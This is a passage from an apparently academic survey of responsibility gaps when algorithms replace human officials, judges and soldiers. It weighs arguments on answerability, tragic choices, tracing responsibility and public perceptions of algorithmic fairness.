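Kolodny also thinks that only natural persons can be our superiors in this way. It seems to him a category mistake to ask whether someone is the equal or inferior of Indonesia or Procter & Gamble. In earlier work, which Sparks and Jayaram cite, he saw an advantage in living under inherited laws, because we have no continuing social relations with the dead and so they cannot be our superiors. Sparks and Jayaram extend this idea to enforcement. The dead can't apply the laws they made for us, but a machine can, and it isn't our superior either.

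This fits Kolodny's theory well but Pettit's less well. Pettit allows a collective agent to dominate, so a ministry that could change its criteria at will might dominate applicants even if no employee ever looked at a file. Even Kolodny leaves room for Müller's worry. He notes that when a family collectively owns a slave, each member can stand above the slave. The people who jointly control an automated system could likewise each stand above those subject to its decisions.

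### Someone to resent

Sparks and Jayaram admit to some unease about their own argument. They expect that anyone who imagines a machine sentencing them to prison will feel uncomfortable, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They think republicans and egalitarians have trouble explaining this discomfort because both concentrate on removing bad relations with the powerful and tend to neglect good ones.

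One explanation is that a judge, unlike a machine, could have been in the defendant's place. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this possibility is enough. If a society picked its lifelong rulers at random in childhood, anyone might have been a ruler, but the rulers' decisions would hardly be democratic.

Sparks and Jayaram put more weight on our ability to judge an official in return. If he treats us badly, we can blame and resent him, and expect him to feel it. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes may not properly blame the upper ones. We can criticise an automated system, but resenting it makes little sense. We can resent its designer, but the designer is further from the decision and can more easily claim not to have foreseen it. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this mutual exposure to blame may be a necessary part of equality, though they are not sure. They compare it to marriage,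 where something essential would be missing if neither partner could be hurt by the other's reproach, but they concede that society isn't like a marriage.

Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the importance of attitudes such as blame and resentment is one of the main unsettled questions in the debate about responsibility gaps. This question is especially awkward for Sparks and Jayaram's argument. They point out that we also have nobody to blame when a clerk merely follows strict rules. An applicant can properly resent an official only if the official was free to decide otherwise, and that freedom is the discretion Sparks and Jayaram wanted to remove. Their concession therefore supports keeping some discretion, but is only a weak reason to employ people who have none.

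Their argument gives republicans and egalitarians a strong reason to automate decisions that officials now make at their discretion, provided that citizens control the system. It does not show that automation is best when we also consider other values, such as good relations with officials.

### Sparing people tragic choices

Automation may also benefit the person who decides. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) discusses choices in which nobody can satisfy both of two moral obligations. His example is a physician who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Some philosophers deny that this is a real dilemma, arguing that no one can have a duty to do the impossible or that one duty outweighs the other.

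Danaher replies with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If someone remembers marrying on a Friday and the calendar shows that the date was a Saturday, the mistaken belief disappears. But someone who gives up a summer in New York for a holiday in Aruba may go on wanting New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like the holiday choice, because people regret the obligation they didn't meet. Danaher adds that even people who are merely uncertain how to rank two values will feel this burden.

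Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, which is comfortable but dishonest. They can take responsibility for it, which develops character but exposes them to guilt and often to unfair blame. Or they can hand the choice to someone else, who suffers instead. His example is the thousands of people Facebook employs to look at disturbing posts so that its users don't have to. He argues that a machine could take over the choice without suffering, but that people gain this relief only if they stop expecting a human to take responsibility for the outcome.

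Danaher limits the proposal to tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who hand over too many decisions may lose the ability to make moral choices themselves. He also considers several objections:

- **A lottery would do.** Three sailors on a raft that can carry two could draw lots. Danaher agrees, but thinks that dividing money between hospitals requires someone or something to weigh many considerations.
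- **People remain responsible for handing over the choice.** He accepts that they are responsible for that decision, but not that they must bear the same responsibility for the outcome. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field are not to blame for where the line falls. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, whoever makes it.
- **Companies will use machines to hide their responsibility.** Danaher wants open discussion, before any handover, of whether the choice really is tragic. If unexpected harm follows, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims.
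- **Software makes the conflict harder to ignore.** Work on risk scores for American defendants showed that several standards of fairness cannot all be met at once, so designers must choose between them. Danaher grants this, but says that designers could leave the trade-offs obscure, as human decision-makers often do.

Danaher's answer to the last objection is hard to combine with the argument from freedom. Sparks and Jayaram want the system to be open so that people can predict and contest its decisions, but Danaher is sometimes willing to keep it opaque to protect people from the burden of choice. An applicant who had lost money would have good reason to prefer the open system.

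Danaher's argument also covers less of the aid office's work than it might seem to. Refusing an applicant who meets every requirement is a mistake, with no competing duty. Deciding how much to spend on aid rather than hospitals, or how many undeserved payments to accept to avoid wrongful refusals, is closer to a tragic choice. A government would normally make those decisions before it installed the software.

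### Sparing people from doing wrong

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, who devised the example of the aid office, have an argument that does cover ordinary mistakes. Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, they hold that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for wrongdoers even if they never lose their jobs, face blame or feel guilty.

To show this, they imagine a parent whose daughter Anna is in hospital after a fight with another girl, Dora. Both girls have the same injuries. One attacked the other, who was defending herself, but the parent doesn't know which girl was the attacker. Munch and colleagues think the parent should hope that it wasn't Anna. To rule out fear of punishment as the reason, they suppose that the security footage is useless, neither girl remembers the fight and nobody will ever find out. They also suppose that both girls die, so the reason can't be that a violent character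 would get Anna into trouble later. They think the parent should still hope that Anna did no wrong.

Unlike Danaher's argument, this one doesn't depend on dilemmas or on anyone feeling bad. Munch and colleagues imagine two racist recruiters who turn down black applicants. One enjoys it and the other does it from habit. Neither faces a dilemma or feels distress, but their lives go worse because of what they do, and replacing them with software would spare them that. The applicants would also benefit if the software were fairer.

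A retributivist, who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, may see no reason to spare them the harm of being responsible. Munch and colleagues reply that this harm may be more than they deserve. They give the example of officials who have misleading information through no fault of their own. But on the usual conditions for blame, such officials may not be blameworthy at all, in which case automation would spare them little wrongdoing.

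A more serious objection is that software also prevents officials from being responsible for right decisions. Munch and colleagues answer partly with a comparison. If a right decision is worth +10 to the decision-maker and a wrong one −10, then two right decisions total +20, and so do three right decisions and one wrong one made out of racial prejudice. They think most people would prefer to be in the first situation, and conclude that a wrong decision must count for more than a right one. But the second situation also includes a victim of prejudice, so people may be responding to the harm done to her.

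They also argue that software can score higher than officials even if right and wrong decisions count equally. If officials are right only 4 times in 10, the average value to them of each decision is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −10) = −2. With software nobody is responsible, so the value is 0.

The staffed aid office is much more accurate than that, with 9,700 right decisions out of 10,000. The same calculation gives (0.97 × 10) + (0.03 × −10) = 9.4, which strongly favors the officials. The software would come out ahead only if responsibility for a wrong decision counted more than 32 times as heavily as responsibility for a right one. That weighting might be plausible for a killing, but it is hard to believe for a clerk's careless error.

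Finally, doctors might call it paternalistic to take away their jobs to protect them from doing wrong. Munch and colleagues accept that this could be a good reason not to automate. They claim only that a responsibility gap has some value, which counts in favour of automation but can be outweighed by other considerations. If a government automates for speed or accuracy, the gap is an additional benefit. Their argument assumes that such gaps exist and that a government can create them on purpose.

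This benefit goes to the officials. The refused applicant might be glad that nobody has wronged her, but she still lacks the money. Munch and colleagues also acknowledge that a responsible person can be useful for giving victims redress and explaining what went wrong.

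## The view that a human being must answer for decisions about people

The refused applicant wants someone to explain the decision to her and either defend it or admit that it was wrong. Several writers think the office owes her this even if it wouldn't make any decision more accurate. On their view, answerability has process value, meaning that it makes a procedure better in itself, whatever the results.

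### Rule by nobody

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) wrote *Reflections on Violence* about student revolts and the bureaucracies they opposed. Since Greek antiquity, people had classified governments by who ruled: one person in a monarchy, a few in an oligarchy, the best in an aristocracy and the many in a democracy. Arendt added bureaucracy, which she called "rule by Nobody" because an intricate system of offices rules and nobody is responsible.

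She argued that rule by nobody could be worse than rule by a tyrant, whose subjects at least know who ought to account for the government. If a tyranny is a government that does not have to account for itself, she concluded, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical of all, because "there is no one left who could even be asked" to give an account.

At the end of the essay, which appeared in The New York Review of Books, she wrote that this leaves people with nobody to argue with, bring a grievance to or put pressure on. All are equally powerless in what she called "a tyranny without a tyrant", and she expected violence to become more attractive as bureaucracy spread. First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody* quotes a related line from her book *On Violence*, where she says it is "impossible to localize responsibility and to identify the enemy".

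Sparks and Jayaram think an applicant is freer when her money doesn't depend on anyone's will, but Arendt would point out that she then has no one to persuade. Arendt also had a reason to worry about machines in particular. She thought even despots depend on people to carry out their orders, so their power collapses when those people stop obeying. The one exception she could imagine was an army of robot soldiers, which might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased.

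Arendt used "rule by nobody" to describe a whole form of government, and the automated aid office is only one part of a working democracy. The office is not rule by nobody if a minister, a parliament or a court can still demand an explanation and change the outcome. Her argument applies to it only if everyone the applicant approaches can say that the decision wasn't theirs.

In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, a discussion paper that draws on Arendt, Heilbrunn (2026) thinks many companies already make decisions that no one answers for. When an AI-assisted hiring system rejects someone, the recruiter points to the software, the supplier points to the statistical model, the engineers say they only designed the architecture, and the managers say they followed procedure. The company may have a complete record of every step, which Heilbrunn calls auditability. He distinguishes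 this from accountability, which requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. The distinction is useful, but he offers only illustrations for his further claim that responsible people become harder to find as record-keeping improves.

### A judge who commits himself

Anyone with the power to change a decision might satisfy Arendt's complaint, but Tasioulas argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that whoever made the decision should be able to answer for it. He discusses appeal judges, and he deliberately favours machines by adopting a "thin" idea of the rule of law, which leaves out democracy and human rights and keeps only formal requirements. He takes these from the legal theorist Lon Fuller. Laws must be general, published in advance, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must act in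 line with them, which Fuller called congruence. Machines ought to be good at congruence, since they don't get tired, take bribes or lose their nerve.

Volokh would be satisfied if a machine's rulings matched the law often enough. Tasioulas replies that this ignores what the requirements of the rule of law are for. He thinks they mainly serve rational autonomy, which is the ability to step back from one's desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against doing something, and act on the result. People can include the law in their reasoning only if they can find out what it is and rely on officials to apply it. If the purpose is to respect people as reasoners, it also matters how an official arrives at a ruling.

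Tasioulas illustrates this with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, work by trial and error. They explain nothing, don't listen, and hurry off to the next patient. The doctor who treats free citizens investigates where the disease came from, learns from the patient and his friends, and prescribes nothing until the patient has agreed to it. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine-learning system trained on a vast store of data. He thinks a court that used such a system would lose explainability, answerability and reciprocity.

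He raises several problems with explanations. A company may keep its algorithm secret, or the designers may not know why it decided as it did. An explanation may also be too technical for a litigant to follow, or it may be the wrong kind, citing facts that may predict an outcome well but don't justify it. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, uses facts such as the names of the judges and law firms.

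Finally, a machine might produce a sound legal justification that played no part in its decision. Tasioulas compares such a justification to fool's gold. Language models can now write clear legal reasons on request, so the complaint that explanations are missing or unreadable is weaker than when he first made this argument in a 2021 lecture. But a well-written opinion doesn't show that its reasons produced the ruling.

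Tasioulas then supposes that engineers solve these problems, perhaps with an old-fashioned expert system whose rules anyone can read. He thinks answerability would still be missing. A human judge commits himself to treating the law as a source of reasons for action, to deciding cases in line with it, and to this particular ruling as what it requires. Because he could have refused any of these commitments, the people he judges can ask him to answer for them. A machine can't consider whether to commit itself to the law, so it can't take responsibility for applying it.

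To show that people value this for its own sake, he describes a litigant who loses, strongly disagrees with the ruling, and is still glad that a judge considered the case and took responsibility for the result. He also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would rather have the algorithm herself but reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even though they know a human might make more errors.

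Reciprocity comes from the judge and the litigant using the same law. The litigant relied on it in deciding what to do, and the judge relies on it in deciding whether she did wrong. At the trial, both give their reasons. Tasioulas thinks this exchange has value even when the court makes a mistake, though he accepts that constant error or a grossly unjust law could destroy that value.

Defenders of automation can reply that people chose the system, picked its training data and decided where to use it, so people must still answer for it. Tasioulas calls this point vitally important. But he says that those people answer in a diffuse way to everyone the system affects, whereas a judge answers directly to the person in front of him. For example, a minister could defend buying the software without justifying its refusal of a particular applicant. Tasioulas therefore worries about losing one kind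 of responsibility that people have reason to value, which could happen even if there were always somebody to blame.

Tasioulas doesn't claim that this rules out machine judges everywhere. He expects the right answer to vary with the area of law, the resources available and the values at stake, and he is open to machines working alongside judges. His argument needs some adjustment to fit the aid office, because a clerk who checks whether an income is below a limit isn't exercising much judgement. She is more like his judge when she has to decide whether rent paid by an applicant's brother counts as income.

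### Bearing the weight of a decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka considers decisions that can change the course of a life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. She argues that the people affected are entitled to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents. To show this respect, somebody has to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the judgement for this particular person while understanding what it will do to that person's life. An official who only reports a machine's conclusion hasn't done that.

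Susienka thinks a machine can't do it either, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible. Doctors and judges also have duties to their own patients and defendants. If they let a machine decide, they would hand those duties to something with no relationship to those people. She distinguishes this loss from a responsibility gap, because it would occur even if every human expert agreed with the machine's decision.

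Danaher wanted machines to relieve people of tragic choices, but Susienka thinks that people who make life-changing decisions ought to feel their weight, and that they lose something if they stop making them. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who feared that citizens would lose their sense of responsibility for their society if they felt shut out of shaping it. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence may start to wonder whether the law should require it. If software passes the sentence, people are less likely to have to face that question.

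Susienka's complaint about statistics is less convincing. She says she deserves a judgement about her own case rather than a report about people with her zip code, and that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. But a doctor who recommends an operation also relies on how similar patients have done, and a patient would be foolish to ignore that evidence. Susienka doesn't need this claim, because her main argument is about who endorses the decision, whatever evidence that person uses.

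*Magnifica Humanitas* (Pope Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and discusses responsibility alongside transparency and governance. Susienka would want more than vigilance, because a carefully supervised program might be fairer to applicants with irregular earnings and still leave nobody who bears the weight of refusing any of them.

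### Killing in war

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, goes further than any of these writers and argues that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. He asks who would be responsible if such a weapon were involved in an atrocity that would normally count as a war crime, and finds no satisfactory answer among the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. He argues that an army can fight justly only if others can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths that occur, and that no one meets this condition when the weapon decides.

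Tasioulas treats answerability as one value among several, and a large enough gain in accuracy might outweigh it. Sparrow considers responsibility a necessary condition, so an army couldn't make up for a lack of it by killing fewer civilians.

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus questions whether an attack is permissible only if someone can be responsible for it. One tradition in the ethics of killing focuses on the intentions of the person using force. Another focuses on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for instance by being responsible for an unjust threat. If the second tradition is right, an attack on a legitimate target could be permissible even if nobody could be responsible for it.

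Leveringhaus is also unconvinced that these weapons are a special threat to human dignity. Someone who programs a weapon to kill civilians in order to frighten the enemy violates the civilians' dignity, but so does someone who bombs them for the same purpose. It is harder to say whether using the weapon against enemy soldiers violates their dignity, because on the usual view soldiers in combat have no moral claim against being killed by the enemy.

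In his later paper *Robots and respect*, Sparrow provisionally concluded that the criticisms he had reviewed up to that point did not rule out every use of autonomous weapons. Some uses in limited roles, against particular kinds of target, might still be ethical. He then looked to just war theory for a new basis for his objection. His original condition is therefore weak support for a general rule about automated decisions, and applying it to benefits would be even stranger, since nobody dies and a ministry can reverse its mistakes.

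### If the machine makes far fewer mistakes

Suppose the automated aid office refused 20 qualified applicants a year, compared with the officials' 200. If 8,000 of the 10,000 applicants qualify and each office makes 100 undeserved payments, the officials send 2,100 refusals and the software sends 1,920. Automation gets 180 more people the money they are owed, but it also leaves 1,920 people with a refusal that no official answers for.

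Anyone who prefers the officials has to believe that what those 1,920 people lose matters more than 180 unpaid benefits. That is hard to accept, especially since all but 20 of the 1,920 didn't qualify. The case for keeping the officials would be much more plausible if the software reduced wrongful refusals only from 200 to 195.

Plato's comparison hides this problem because nothing in it suggests that the slave doctor cures more people. In Microsoft's study, the AI system correctly diagnosed more than twice as many of the complex cases as the physicians. A seriously ill patient who knew that might well choose the better diagnosis over the conversation.

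Tasioulas can agree, since he leaves open how much weight answerability should have against gains in accuracy. Susienka also accepts that using AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and that long delays have led some governments to use it. She wouldn't stop people from choosing an AI judge, as someone might if their country has a history of applying the law unfairly. But she argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones. She cites Huq as an advocate of such a right, although he rejected a general right to a human decision.

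Despite these concessions, Susienka still cares about more than results. If the better system leaves nobody to bear the weight of its decisions, she thinks people have lost something and should try to limit the damage. Someone who judged decisions only by their results would see a loss only if the lack of a responsible official eventually made the results worse. Susienka also worries that governments that come to rely on AI will have less reason to hire and train people who could decide instead.

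### Whether officials answer to the people they judge

Tasioulas expects critics to complain that he compares real machines with ideal judges, when real judges can also be hard to understand, often publish reasons that justify a decision they had already reached, and may be difficult to hold accountable for it. He says this needs investigation, but that human judges could at least do better, which gives people something to hope for.

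That hope would have been little comfort to a Colombian asylum seeker assigned to the stricter of the two Miami judges. The possibility still has some practical value, because people can reproach an official who refuses to explain himself, and his superiors can order him to explain. Neither would make sense with a machine that is incapable of answering. But if nobody reproaches him or orders him to explain, the applicant is hardly better off than she would be with software.

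Kristina Stern, an appeal judge in New South Wales, points out in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that juries give no reasons and that nobody can test whether they followed the judge's directions, yet people accept their verdicts. She suggests that the trouble with machines may be the lack of a human and moral framework rather than the lack of explanations. She thinks juries also lack reciprocity, whereas Tasioulas thinks they extend it by letting ordinary citizens take part in judging.

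Juries are less of a problem for Susienka's account. Jurors may feel the full weight of sending someone to prison even if they never have to explain why. So bearing the weight of a decision differs from being answerable for it. A defender of juries can say that bearing the weight is enough, but that would not satisfy an applicant who wants to know why she didn't get her money.

Stern also notes that governments in some countries put political pressure on courts. Even a well-intentioned judge's stated reasons may then leave out part of what led to the decision, and a machine might have advantages over such a court that it wouldn't have over an independent one. But she warns that governments and private companies could influence the software too.

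Susienka doubts that it is enough to have a person check the machine's decision and sign it, because people who supervise such systems come under pressure to accept their output and have little reason to override it. She quotes a report in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash. They have only partial control of the system, and their main function is to take the blame when it fails.

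### Experiments on whether people find machines fair

Psychologists and lawyers have tested whether the public shares these concerns. The answer matters in practice, since earlier research suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments in which Americans read about a legal decision and rated how fair the process was.

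In the first experiment, every participant read about a man named John Smith who gets an unfavourable decision. Some read that he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens. Others read that he is denied bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, or that he gets the maximum sentence of 15 years because a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her.

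Chen and colleagues also varied three features of the process at random:

- Either a human or an algorithm made the decision. The descriptions presented both as highly competent.
- John either had a hearing or did not. With the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.
- The reasoning was either easy to follow, because it used a flowchart, or too complex to describe in simple terms.

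Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. A hearing improved the ratings of both humans and algorithms, and Chen and colleagues found that hearings and understandable decisions could both narrow the gap. People rated the two about equally fair when the algorithm offered one of these advantages and the human did not. The US National Center for State Courts (2023) noted that a hearing may improve an algorithm's fairness ratings more than clear reasoning does.

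Chen and colleagues then explored which beliefs might account for the preference for humans. Beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of it than beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the judge understood his position. This is awkward for Tasioulas, since it suggests that many people prefer human judges mainly because they expect better decisions from them. If so, good evidence that a machine is more accurate might eventually remove the preference.

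The finding isn't conclusive, because the analysis was exploratory and the participants were judging what happened to a stranger in a story. The offenders Dhami described had experienced criminal justice themselves and still wanted a human judge, even if that meant more errors, though her report of their views is anecdotal. Not everyone prefers human authorities. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, which she thinks may partly reflect mistrust between people.

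The newest experiments tested the compromise that Susienka distrusts, in which a human consults the algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated decisions about sentences, bail and arbitration. Some of the decisions came from a human alone, some from an algorithm alone, and the rest from a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Overall, human review eliminated the difference in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. It eliminated the difference among white and conservative participants, but only reduced it among Black liberals.

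Chen and colleagues warn that this makes "human-washing" possible, in which token human oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. By Susienka's standard, an official who signs after a quick glance has not borne the weight of the decision. But a ministry that judged its aid office by ratings like these could satisfy most people by adding that official's signature to the letter.

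## The view that someone is always responsible

Some philosophers think that someone is always responsible for an automated decision. If a ministry adds an official's signature to an automated refusal, that official may not be the person responsible. But somebody proposed the software, somebody tested it, and a minister approved it knowing that it would sometimes refuse people who qualified. On this view, the idea that no one is responsible is an illusion, or an excuse that suits the people who set up the process. If they are right, a government can automate its decisions and still have people who are responsible for them.

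### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

A man drinks heavily, drives home and hits a cyclist. At the moment of the crash he is too drunk to steer, so he lacks the control that blame normally requires. This doesn't excuse him, because he was sober when he decided to drink without arranging another way home. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing", because they trace responsibility for something a person couldn't control back to an earlier choice that he could, provided he could have foreseen what it might lead to.

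Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue for this view using the example of a driver who has epilepsy. He knows he might have a seizure at the wheel, he can weigh that risk against his wish to drive himself, and he drives anyway. If he has a seizure and injures a cyclist, they think he is responsible, though he may not deserve much punishment. They say the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of someone who uses a self-driving car. Neither can predict a particular accident, but the kinds of accident that can happen are well known, and anyone who hasn't thought about them should have.

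They also compare the commander to an officer who gives a weapon to a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, few people would blame the child, but most would blame the officer, even though he couldn't control what the child did.

Tracing also weakens Matthias's argument about learning systems. The engineers may not be able to predict a particular refusal, but the ministry could have learned the error rate before it switched the system on.

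In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object that foreseeing a risk isn't enough to make someone responsible. Someone who goes on holiday knows that she might be mugged, but she isn't responsible if it happens. The comparison is not very close, since the mugger makes his own choice to rob her, and she risks only her own safety, whereas the ministry puts other people at risk.

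The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022) raises the harder problem that a justified decision to risk a bad outcome, if neither negligent nor reckless, may not make anyone responsible for that outcome. A ministry that replaces its officials with more accurate software may have chosen well, unlike the drunk driver, whose choice was plainly wrong. A closer match would be a driver with epilepsy who had gone years without a seizure and whose doctor had cleared him to drive. Most people would hesitate to blame him if he had a seizure and crashed. Tracing therefore supports blaming people for reckless deployment much better than for careful deployment.

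### What a commander controls

Himmelreich avoids this problem by arguing for answerability rather than blame. In his main example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes a column of surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them.

He accepts that responsibility requires control, which he defines strictly. A commander controls an outcome only if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave a certain order and would not happen if she didn't. By that standard she doesn't control the bombing of these soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led the drone to bomb someone else, or nobody. But she controls whether there is any risk of such a bombing, since without her order the drone would not be looking for targets.

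Himmelreich points out that three tempting claims can't all be true: that the commander had no control over this particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for this particular bombing. Philosophers who rely on tracing give up the claim that responsibility requires control over the outcome itself. Himmelreich gives up the claim that she is responsible for this particular bombing, but he thinks she is responsible for taking the risk. He compares her to a killer with two captives who starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer's lack of control over which captive died is no defence.

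The killer meant to do harm and the commander didn't, so Himmelreich adds another case. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to reach an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team may deserve no blame, but others can still ask her to justify the decision, and she may owe an apology to those it harmed.

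In the aid office, the minister would have to answer for exposing 8,000 qualified applicants to a 1 in 40 chance of a wrongful refusal, but not explain why a particular applicant was among the 200 wrongly refused. Tasioulas wants somebody to stand by the ruling in the individual case, and Himmelreich's argument doesn't identify anyone who does. Himmelreich also doesn't say how unlikely a harm can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took.

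### Blameless harm and indirect blame

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible, so it must be possible to blame someone. The two parts of the definition therefore contradict each other.

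This argument succeeds against their own definition but not obviously against others. Himmelreich's definition requires only that a human who did the same thing would have been responsible, which can be true even if there is no reason to blame anybody. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that software that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a young child does damage. The reply is less convincing when adults have given the child an adult's job, as the officer did with the child soldier.

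Their account of individual cases is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the contradiction. They think people who see a responsibility gap have usually overlooked one of two possibilities. The harm may be nobody's fault, however terrible it is, as when a careful, sober driver has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. Or somebody may be to blame indirectly. In their example, a factory machine injures a worker. The people running the machine have an excuse, because checking its safety was the job of safety officers and managers. If those people neglected the job, they are to blame, even though they were nowhere near the machine.

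A self-driving car has no operator in this sense, so anyone looking for the culprit has to start with the engineers, manufacturers and regulators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude, as Königs does, that people can't escape blame by deliberately setting up a machine to do wrong for them.

They think the important question is whether the system exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. If it does, it has what they call a control gap, which its makers and regulators have a duty to close. Those makers and regulators could redesign the system, give a human more control over it, or restrict where it can operate, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

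Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke don't think an acceptable level of risk is enough to excuse a machine's wrongs. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than his colleagues is not blamed any less when he does something wrong, so they see no reason why a machine's low error rate should turn its wrongs into accidents. But the employee isn't to blame for an error that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A ministry, however, couldn't excuse an easily preventable refusal by pointing out how rare such refusals are.

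### Unforeseen harms and small faults

Tracing fails if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Lauwaert and Oimann concede this, and claim only that a lack of control doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap. Porter's doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), is about such cases.

How common they are depends on how specific the foresight has to be. The ministry can expect some wrongful refusals, but it might well not foresee that the software would begin refusing everyone with a hyphen in their surname. Himmelreich thinks general foresight is usually enough, because everyone knows that mistakes happen and people in authority should take more care when more is at stake. That seems reasonable for answerability, but general foresight is too little for serious blame, since anyone who introduces something new can foresee that something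 might go wrong.

Even when someone is at fault, the fault may be much smaller than the harm. Suppose an official skips one test on a long list because the supplier is late, and the software then cuts off 3,000 families. She did something wrong, but it would be harsh to blame her for all of their hardship. The philosopher Christian List has argued that the humans involved may together bear less responsibility than we would assign to a person who had done what the software did.

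Veluwenkamp and Hindriks see no reason why responsibility should add up. They think people who expect it to are again treating the machine as if it were a human wrongdoer. Lauwaert and Oimann likewise accept that technology can reduce responsibility without removing it. A soldier who kills the wrong man with a pistol is more responsible than one who relies on a faulty drone to identify his target, but the second is still responsible to some extent.

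They seem right that a terrible result doesn't prove that anyone did something terrible. But this comes close to agreeing with people who believe in responsibility gaps. If a gap is a harm that no one is *fully* to blame for, the official who skipped the test helped create one. The remaining dispute is whether the 3,000 families are missing anything they were entitled to.

### An abundance of people who must answer

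Kiener (2024) thinks, in *AI and Responsibility*, that the trouble with AI is that it leaves too many people responsible. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed.

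Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable in this sense if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. Evidence that the driver took proper care can save him from blame, but he still has to answer for the harm.

The argument for this draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting anyone. Kiener thinks that now the driver has hit a child, the next best thing includes answering to the parents.

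Many people meet these conditions when an autonomous vehicle crashes. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and both Carol and Dan must answer for it. Kiener denies that each person is less responsible simply because more people are involved. A small contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, but it doesn't cancel it. However, he doesn't hold someone responsible if their faulty part would have caused the crash but something else caused it first.

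By this standard, the lawyer, designer, clerk and supervisor who together refused the applicant with the well-paid brother all owe her an answer. Kiener sees that it is impractical to hold everyone answerable, but arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few.

Philosophers have suggested several ways to choose who is responsible. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, who also worry that nobody will be held accountable if everyone is responsible, would choose the user. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, so a person who sends one out to pursue his goals lends it his own right and must answer for what it does. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* recommends looking at who had control beforehand and who expected to benefit personally. Kiener suggests that someone can volunteer. If the minister publicly takes responsibility for the software, the applicant can fairly hold her to it.

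Whoever comes forward may not have much to tell the applicant. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if nobody can understand how a system reached its conclusion, a human intermediary can't justify that conclusion and can at best explain why people were using the system. Kiener would count this as an answer, because he doesn't require a detailed explanation. An acknowledgement may matter a great deal to the parents of a dead child, but the applicant wants to know whether the refusal was correct, and she can't learn that from four people explaining that they did their best.

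### How people hide their responsibility

If so many people are responsible, it may seem strange that victims have such trouble getting an answer from any of them. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers, which Cooper and colleagues have since applied to machine learning:

- **Many hands.** This is the problem that Thompson had already described among public officials.
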